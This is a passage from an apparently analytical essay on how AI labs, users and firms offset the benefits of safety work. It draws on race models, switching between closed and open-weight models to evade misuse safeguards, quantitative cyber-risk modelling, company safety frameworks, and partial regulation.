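Labs under the common rule are holding back a great deal, so they have a lot of room to speed up when safety improves. They are still far safer than the racing labs, and speeding up adds 1.7 points to their risk, compared with 3.1 for the racing labs. A high offset share can therefore go with a low level of risk.

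The labs' response can change which policy looks better. Gan calculates that the best common speed rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would reduce risk to 47%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% on safety would reduce risk to 45.9% if speed didn't change, so the safety requirement has a slightly larger gross effect. Once the labs speed up, however, the requirement leaves a risk of 53.6%, more than 6 points higher than under the speed rule. The speed rule keeps its full effect because it fixes the labs' speed.

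Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, audits can lower risk only by increasing or improving safety work, and the labs then offset part of that reduction by speeding up. He doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

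A lab that slows down alone can reduce risk by more than its direct contribution because its rivals slow down too, but the reduction is much smaller than under a common rule. Suppose one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%. By Gan's equations, risk would fall from 75% to about 61% if the other two kept their shares at 50%. They instead cut them to 35%, so risk falls to 57% and the offset share is about −0.3. This reduction is still only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the prize is worth less than three times a lab's other business, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

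Publishing research could slow the race without any rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger from its own research. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the speed the common rule would set. This case is idealized, because real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals that could use what they publish.

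### What depends on Gan's assumptions

In this game, the labs choose only how fast to go, and Gan sets their safety effort and any changes to it. He does this partly because his labs get no benefit from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move the computing power used to serve customers into safety. The offset shares in his experiments therefore measure only the response in speed, and an estimator would have to subtract any crowding out separately.

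The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, and the 40% risk under strict regulation are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40% figure. He assumes the 50% research share himself, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how labs racing at 50% would respond to a change, but it isn't evidence that real labs race at 50%.

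Some of Gan's results don't depend on these numbers. A racing lab always requires a larger reduction in hazard before it will wait than labs acting together would, and adding a lab increases the reduction each one requires. Gan's conclusion that racing labs are also faster relies on the value of a month rising with research speed, which is true in his baseline but not for every set of inputs. The sizes of the offsets depend entirely on the numbers.

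When Gan lowers the baseline risk to 25%, a common rule still helps, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. He doesn't repeat the safety experiments at this level, so the 0.26 figure applies only to the more dangerous scenario. Below a baseline risk of about 12%, labs wouldn't choose a 50% research share however strong the contest, because they would go faster even without a prize. The calibration also fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

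All the labs in this race know the hazard exactly and calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a simpler race, in which they choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. This suggests that the benefit of a safety method could be offset by different amounts among leaders and followers, which a model with three identical labs can't represent. But the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe in Gan's model ruins everyone.

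### Firms that can pace themselves

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm has developed beyond the level that safety has reached.

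The firms can therefore race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Profits grow at rate *α* with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever a firm is ahead of safety. For firms that start level with each other and with safety, the results are:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
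- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
- Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own, given the current state of the race. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths of it. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would race in the first case and pace in the second. Faster safety progress reduces risk partly by changing the firms' behavior, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth.

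But rapid safety progress doesn't always end the race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far a firm is ahead of safety. If safety advances quickly, racing firms never get far ahead of it, so racing becomes less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that this happens whenever the hazard grows by less than 4 per unit of distance. Pacing may also be possible, but better safety research can't guarantee that the firms will choose it.

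A project that lowers the hazard firms face when capabilities are ahead of safety has the opposite effect on their incentives. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the constant hazard is 1.2, so the firms pace and face no risk. If the project cuts the hazard to 0.4, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms race with a one-in-three chance of disaster in each unit of time. The project's gross effect is zero because pacing firms never face the hazard, but its net effect is harmful. In this model, a funder should therefore prefer work that helps safety keep up with capabilities to work that lowers the hazard when safety falls behind, at least while firms are pacing. If the firms would race with or without the project, lowering the hazard reduces risk.

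Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who track a firm's internal models would shorten the time before rivals notice, so the evaluators' work could reduce risk without making any model safer.

### A ceiling on risk or a limit on computing power

The form of a rule determines whether safety work under it makes development safer or faster. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan compares rules for a single lab. He represents the rival only as a deadline. If the lab falls more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, the rival could overtake it.

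Under a risk ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to keep its monthly hazard within a set limit, so better safety research mostly lets it go faster. The lab falls 12 months behind schedule at the baseline productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. While the ceiling binds, the lab uses any improvement to go faster and its monthly hazard stays the same, as in the simple rule based on OpenAI's framework in the previous section.

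If a regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power for capability research and safety research, the lab finishes on the same date however productive safety research is, so the whole benefit of a better safety method goes into lower risk. With 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety, the takeoff lasts 30 months. But if safety research produces no knowledge, the same limit raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points in Gan's scenario, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models.

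Safety research can still be valuable when the offset share under a ceiling is near 1. In Gan's model, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 12-month deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the baseline. A policy that puts all computing power into safety for the first year, and all that can be spared after that, meets both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the baseline. A project that raised productivity from 0.5 to 0.7 times the baseline would therefore let the leading lab obey the ceiling without being overtaken. An estimator should count that benefit, which doesn't appear in the lab's monthly hazard.

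### Cheaper computing power for developers

In Gan's model, racing labs can't choose how much to spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. It examines whether cheaper computing power reduces the chance of a disaster.

Whether cheaper computing power improves safety depends on how strongly performance and safety respond to it. In this model, a developer's performance is proportional to the computing power it uses for performance, raised to the exponent *β*. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to the computing power it uses for safety, raised to the exponent *α*, divided by its performance raised to the exponent *θ*. If it doubles the computing power it uses for each, those odds change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5,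 the odds improve by 19% when *θ* is 0.5 and worsen by 16% when *θ* is 1.5. For two identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety if *θ* is above *α*/*β* and increases it if *θ* is below.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing only the more careful developer can backfire, because a small subsidy puts pressure on the rival to skimp on safety. A very large subsidy works better, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on that instead. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them mathematically.

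A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn leads to similar advice for markets with few developers. According to UChicago Harris (2026), they find that more firms make a race faster and riskier, but extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and capability. A grant of computing power might reduce risk in a market with two developers but raise it in a market with six. An estimate of the grant's value has to specify how many developers are racing and how they would use the extra computing power.

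## Misuse safeguards when open-weight models are available

Users respond to safety work, as developers do. If a company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the user can try another company's model or download an open-weight one. How much harm refusals prevent depends on how many refused users switch and how much the substitute helps them.

### A formula for switching

A first estimate needs three numbers. The safeguard stops a share *b* of attempts to misuse the model. A share *s* of the people it stops switch to a substitute, which is *q* times as effective for their purpose. Harm here means the harm that AI adds to what people could do without it, so someone who gives up on AI adds none. The safeguard reduces this harm by the proportion

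*b*(1 − *sq*)

The gross effect is *b*, and the offset share is *sq*.

If *b* is 0.9, *s* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, the safeguard stops 90 of 100 equally harmful attempts, and 54 of the blocked users switch to a substitute. Because the substitute is half as effective, those 54 users do as much harm as 27 of the original attempts. The other 10 attempts get past the safeguard, so 37% of the harm remains and the net reduction is 63%. If *q* is 0.9 instead, the reduction is only 41%. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. The table gives the reduction for other values, with *b* still at 0.9.

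| Effectiveness of the substitute (*q*) | 30% switch | 60% switch | 90% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 65.7% | 41.4% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 36.0% | 9.0% |

A good substitute limits how much harm even the strongest safeguard can prevent. With *q* at 0.9 and 60% of users switching, a safeguard that stopped every attempt would prevent only 46% of the harm.

A better substitute will probably also attract more users, an effect that an elasticity of substitution would measure. If *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reduction drops from 63% to 25%, rather than to the 41% it would be if *s* stayed at 0.6. An estimator who updates *q* but not *s* will therefore overstate the safeguard's remaining effect.

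The safeguard increases harm only if *sq* is above 1, which requires a substitute more useful to the attacker than the original. An open-weight model could be more useful because a company can watch for abuse of its own service, and might catch someone who would have succeeded with an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them or trace misuse to its source. But if 60% of users switch, the substitute would have to be at least 1.67 times as effective for the safeguard to increase harm.

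### Who switches

Tse and colleagues, of the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of potential attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They think well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from the largest open-weight models, because these models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and adapt. That would keep *s* low for ordinary users, but it could rise quickly if a skilled team shared a modified model that less skilled people can run.

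Many people already use open-weight models for some kinds of misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is weak evidence about *s* for biological weapons, where an attacker needs much more than a model.

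Differences between users also make averages misleading. Suppose novices and professionals would each cause half of the harm. Among novices, 30% switch and *q* is 0.5. Among professionals, 90% switch and *q* is 0.9, because they can get more out of the substitute. With *b* at 0.9, the safeguard prevents 76.5% of the novices' harm and 17.1% of the professionals', or 46.8% overall. Putting the average values of *s* and *q* (0.6 and 0.7) into the formula gives 52.2%. This estimate is too high because the people most likely to switch also lose the least by switching.

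### As open-weight models catch up

Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. To see what such a lag means for a safeguard, suppose that a company releases a model with a new dangerous ability. On that day the best open-weight substitute is half as effective, and it improves steadily until it matches the company's model at the end of the lag. With *b* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.6, the safeguard prevents:

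| Months after release | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 56.3% |
| 6 | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Average over the first year | 42.8% | 49.5% |

The real difference between the columns is probably larger, since a shorter lag would usually mean a better substitute on the first day.

If the company keeps releasing better models and the lag stays the same, *q* can remain at 0.5 for its newest model. The safeguard on that model then always prevents 63% of the harm. But if the harm that the newest model could do doubles every year, the amount that the safeguard doesn't prevent also doubles, even though it stays at 37% of the total.

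A delay can be valuable even if everyone eventually switches to an equally good substitute. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window," in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. If defenders use this time well, attackers will do less damage once open-weight models catch up. The formula omits this benefit because it treats the harm from each attempt as fixed, so an estimator should add the benefit separately.

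Defenses that work against any model remain just as effective when people switch models. Tse and colleagues mention better cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Suppose such a program would cut the harm from all models by 45%, half the gross effect of a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts. With *s* at 0.6, the safeguard is better only while *q* is below 0.83. A funder who expects open-weight models to catch up soon therefore has a reason to move money from safeguards to defenses.

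### Measuring a model against what already exists

Marginal-risk analysis compares a new model with the tools people already have. Suppose one type of cyberattack would cost its victims $20 million a year without AI, $35 million if attackers had the best open-weight model, and $50 million if they had a company's new model with no safeguards. The new model adds $30 million compared with a world without AI, but its marginal risk is the $15 million it adds compared with the open-weight model.

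This calculation is a special case of the switching formula. The open-weight model adds half as much harm as the new one, so *q* is 0.5. If all refused users switched, a perfect safeguard would save $15 million, which equals the marginal risk. If only 60% switched, it would save $21 million. Analysts who estimate marginal risk with every available model in the baseline assume that attackers use the best of them, so they undervalue safeguards when switching is difficult.

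Tse and colleagues think this approach helps settle arguments about open-weight releases, but they write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Without that comparison, a company can report that its model gives dangerous help, but an estimator can't tell how much of it a refused user would have found elsewhere. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can easily track how widely open-weight models spread or what people do with them, which makes *s* hard to estimate too.

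OpenAI made one such comparison in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

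On that test, *q* looks close to 1, but a test score doesn't measure how much of an attack someone could carry out. Small differences in score may matter a lot if one missing step would make the attack fail, or not at all if the main obstacle is getting materials. The closed models have also improved since then. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b added little to what other open-weight models already offered, but weaker evidence about the value of safeguards on a closed model in 2026.

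The comparison also has to account for how people could modify an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it, not by how it behaves on release. If an estimator compares a closed model with an unmodified open-weight one that refuses most dangerous requests, *q* will be too low.

### Risk models for AI misuse

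In December 2025, researchers led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published a method for producing figures like the $20 million and $50 million in the example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
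2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate. For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate every part for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose indicators of an AI model's ability, such as the hardest task it can do on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model of that ability. The increase in risk is called uplift.
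6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible annual losses.

In the simplest case, expected losses are the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the success rate and the loss per success. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, expected losses are $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 125 and the success rate to 4%, expected losses rise to $50 million. An attack usually has several steps, and its success rate is the product of each step's chance of success, given success at the step before.

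The baseline comes from incident reports, case studies and other past data, and a specialist checks it. To test whether such checks work, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is reassuring, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

Experts first estimate uplift individually, then discuss their estimates as a group and revise them. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. The simulation repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and calculates the resulting losses. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

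In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with two sets of 40 tasks, one drawn from hacking competitions and one from real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Because the process is slow, these experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists.

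Risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI available in October 2025, and higher still with a model that could do all the benchmark tasks. The risk from amateur phishing rose the most at the 2025 level. Risk appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude had reasoned that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers, but the falls also came partly from Claude often setting narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

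Claude and the human experts gave similar probabilities where the researchers could compare them, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger than Claude's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a gap this large is a good reason to follow that advice.

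AI has also advanced since October 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The results for a model that could do every benchmark task are therefore probably more relevant now.

### Adding switching to the risk models

Neither paper models users who switch between AI systems. The cyber models assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, whether through a closed model or an open-weight one. They are therefore suitable for estimating what an AI could do without safeguards, but not for estimating how much a safeguard helps.

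In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as one way to include safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on most models, which would mean a low *b* in the switching formula. They expect the factor to become more important as safeguards improve.

The access factor would still need to account for switching, because robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model but the same attackers could do harm with another one. In the example, AI adds $30 million to baseline losses of $20 million. The factor should multiply only the $30 million, since attackers without AI still cause the other $20 million. A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts leaves an access factor of 0.1 and total losses of $23 million. If 60% of refused users switch to a substitute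 that is half as effective, the factor becomes 0.37 and total losses are $31.1 million. Leaving out switching overstates the safeguard's benefit by $8.1 million, or 43%.

An estimator could get *q* from the existing method by running the model once with the ability of the best closed system and once with that of the best open-weight system, then dividing the second uplift by the first. The cyber models can already represent a mix of AI systems with different abilities. The methodology paper also recommends recording the progress of both open and closed models when studying trends in real attacks, because people can use them for different things. No comparable shortcut exists for *s*, so the experts would have to estimate how many refused attackers would switch.

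Defenders also respond, but the cyber models leave out improvements in defense on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If that is wrong, the cyber models overstate the harm from both the original AI model and its substitute.

### What companies' policies say about rivals' models

OpenAI uses the logic of substitution in the *Preparedness Framework* that it published in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI notes, this can limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. The company may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming what has happened. It must also:

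- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI said that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. However, OpenAI still referred to the April 2025 update when it assessed Astra on September 1.

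Only the first condition depends on substitution. Suppose OpenAI relaxed a safeguard so that it stopped 60% of attempts instead of 90%. With *s* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.5, the share of harm prevented would fall from 63% to 42%, which would clearly fail the condition. With both *s* and *q* at 0.95, it would fall from 8.8% to 5.9%, which OpenAI might not consider meaningful. The framework has no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase.

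The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains that the company used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole," because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

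The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its own plans include keeping or improving its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. So OpenAI could relax an existing safeguard in response to a rival's unprotected model, while Anthropic's policy makes additional safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's approach fits the formula better when substitutes are excellent, but a mistaken estimate of *s* or *q* could make it weaken a useful protection.

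*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the new policy by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions also let the company drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research center GovAI is concerned that other companies will use the change in policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

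### When every developer compares itself with the others

Bengio and colleagues' warning that small marginal risks accumulate applies to safeguards as well as releases. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and a refused user always tries the other one. Each company correctly calculates that a safeguard on its own model alone would prevent no misuse, which gives it a reason not to add one. But if both added safeguards that stopped 90% of attempts, and the safeguards failed independently, 81% of attempts would fail on both models.

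As with the three teams that developed RLHF, the estimated impact of one company's safeguard can correctly be zero even when the estimate for a rule or agreement covering both companies is 81%.

OpenAI's third condition limits this process but doesn't stop it. A company with such a clause must stay more protective than the least careful developer, but every company with one may still weaken its safeguards toward that developer's level. Competition to release models sooner would add to the pressure to do so.

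One reply to the objection is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a model that makes these weapons much easier to build than they were then counts as dangerous even if ten other models do the same. For help with new weapons of this kind, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

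A fixed baseline addresses only part of the objection. In OpenAI's framework, it determines whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but the clause on rivals can still lower the level of safeguards required. The comparison with 2021 or 2023 shows how much risk has built up, but estimating how much of that risk one more safeguard would remove today also requires a comparison with current substitutes.

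Tse and colleagues' recommendations have a similar problem. They call for the most intensive testing of open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, an open-weight model that would once have needed an outside audit could qualify for simplified testing. To address this, they propose suspending a release whenever a model crosses a fixed red line and regularly reviewing whether the accumulated increase in ability warrants a stricter threshold.

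### A safeguard on the substitute

A developer of open-weight models can reduce *q* directly. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to the article, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

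For a rough idea of what this did to safeguards on closed models, suppose that effectiveness is proportional to the test score and that the closed model is as good as an unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro. With *b* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.6, the results are:

| Best available substitute | Hacking score | *q* | Harm the closed model's safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor | 33% | 0.36 | 70% |
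| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 0.90 | 42% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | 1 | 36% |

On these assumptions, the new model without filtering would have lowered the reduction from the closed model's safeguard by 34 percentage points, and filtering prevented about 6 points of that loss. This is more than the closed developer could have gained by perfecting its own safeguard. With an unfiltered Kimi available, stopping 100% of attempts instead of 90% would raise the reduction only from 36% to 40%. The filtering also reduces harm from people who would have used Kimi from the start, whom the formula doesn't count.

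Filtering has an advantage over safeguards added after training, because removing a model's refusals alone can't restore an ability it never learned. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defenses available for open-weight models, though not a complete one. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted later harmful training much better than models patched afterward, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

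Casper and colleagues are more guarded. They report that filtering training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk in some experiments, but that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on an entire field of science or engineering. One method took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. An estimate of filtering's impact should therefore subtract any loss to defenders who would have used the model to find and fix security flaws.

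Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how the developers of GLM-5.3 first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Such a delay keeps *q* low for a few more months and gives defenders time to prepare.

Both measures depend on what other open-weight developers do. Attackers can choose among all available models, so the one most useful to them determines *q*. If another company released an equally capable model without filtering, *q* would return to 1 in the example, and the closed model's safeguard would again prevent only 36% of the harm.

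## Safety rules that bind only part of the industry

A law can require safeguards that no company would add on its own, but it may cover only companies at one stage of production or in one country. Those companies depend on or compete with companies the law doesn't cover, so an estimate of the law's effect has to include how both groups respond.

### A weak standard for one of two companies

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator and two companies. One company makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. They act in this order:

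1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the specialist's finished product, for the model it starts from, or for both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker brings the model to safety level *x*.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, *y*, and the companies share the revenue.

These levels are points on an abstract scale, not probabilities. In the paper's worked example, revenue equals *y*, because customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the model maker gets a share *d* of the revenue, the payoffs are:

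model maker: *d* × *y* − *x*²

specialist: (1 − *d*) × *y* − (*y* − *x*)²

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Suppose the model maker and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until another unit would cost more than the half unit of revenue it brings, which happens at 0.25. It adds this much regardless of the model maker's contribution. The model maker also contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the model maker contributed nothing, its payoff would drop to 0.125.

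Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. If the model maker contributes nothing, the specialist now has to reach 0.4 alone. It would earn 0.2 in revenue and spend 0.16, so it would stay in business. The model maker would also earn 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it nets by contributing. It therefore stops contributing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

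The table applies the paper's formulas to other standards, still with an equal split.

| Minimum standard | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
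| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard that binds only the specialist has no effect if set below 0.375, lowers safety if set between 0.375 and 0.5, and raises safety if set above 0.5. If it were set above 2, the product would lose money and neither company would make it.

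Laufer and colleagues use the standard of 0.49 in their own proof, but they let the companies renegotiate the revenue split to maximize the companies' combined payoff. The model maker then takes about 88% of the revenue, each company contributes 0.245, and the specialist makes no profit. Final safety is again 0.49. They also prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak standard backfires. The range of harmful standards is wider when the model maker has the larger share. It runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the model maker gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets 80%.

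The 0.4 standard has a gross effect of zero, because the product would comply even if nobody changed their behavior, but its net effect is a loss of 0.1. With a gross effect of zero, the offset share is undefined, as it was when safety work led Trammell's developer to take a risk it had been avoiding. Under a 0.6 standard, the gross and net effects are both a gain of 0.1, so the offset share is zero even though the model maker leaves most of its former work to the specialist.

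An estimator therefore needs to know how safe the product would have been without the rule. Suppose the regulator sets a standard of 0.5 and doesn't know whether companies would otherwise reach 0.4 or 0.6. With an equal split, safety ends up at 0.5 in both cases. If 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the rule's expected effect on safety is zero.

A single standard can also raise safety in some fields and lower it in others. In an example with three specialists who use the same model, a standard of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and lowers total safety. Adding a standard of 0.8 for the model maker avoids the loss and still improves the least safe product.

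### Why both companies can gain from stricter standards

In the last row of the table, standards of 0.5 and 1 double the product's safety and raise each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this by agreement, because once the model maker had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 (a payoff of 0.3125) than by adding the 0.5 it had promised (0.25). The model maker's payoff would then drop to 0.125. Expecting this, the model maker wouldn't contribute as much. A law makes the promise enforceable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

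A standard of 1 for the specialist alone also achieves a safety level of 1 but leaves the specialist with no profit. The standard for the model maker spares the specialist most of the work, so the specialist has a reason to support the law.

In a second version of the model, the companies choose both safety and performance. Across nearly 50,000 simulated games, the best combinations of the two came from standards that covered both companies. If improving safety and performance together costs less than improving each separately, a company that has to add safety can also add performance more cheaply, and may exceed the safety standard. If work on one makes the other more expensive, the companies invest less in performance, or one works on safety and the other on performance.

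These results could change which campaign a funder supports. Suppose one campaign has an 80% chance of winning a standard of 0.4 for specialists, and another has a 10% chance of winning the pair of standards in the last row. In expectation, the first would lower safety by 0.08 and the second would raise it by 0.05, so the first is the one to avoid even though it is much more likely to succeed.

A standard can backfire only if companies would have exceeded it voluntarily. In the basic model, companies provide safety because customers pay for it. If customers paid nothing for safety, unregulated companies would provide none, and no standard could make things worse. A standard is therefore more likely to backfire for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

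The result also depends on strict enforcement. If the specialist could ignore the standard, the model maker couldn't count on the specialist to make up the shortfall.

### When customers' accident costs reach the model maker

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a similar market. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider pays nothing. But the provider invests in safety before negotiating its fees, and each fee includes a share of what the firm gains from using the model, so a safer model earns the provider more.

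After agreeing on a fee, each firm decides how much safety training to add. Its best choice is

firm's own safety work = max(0, *K* − provider's contribution)

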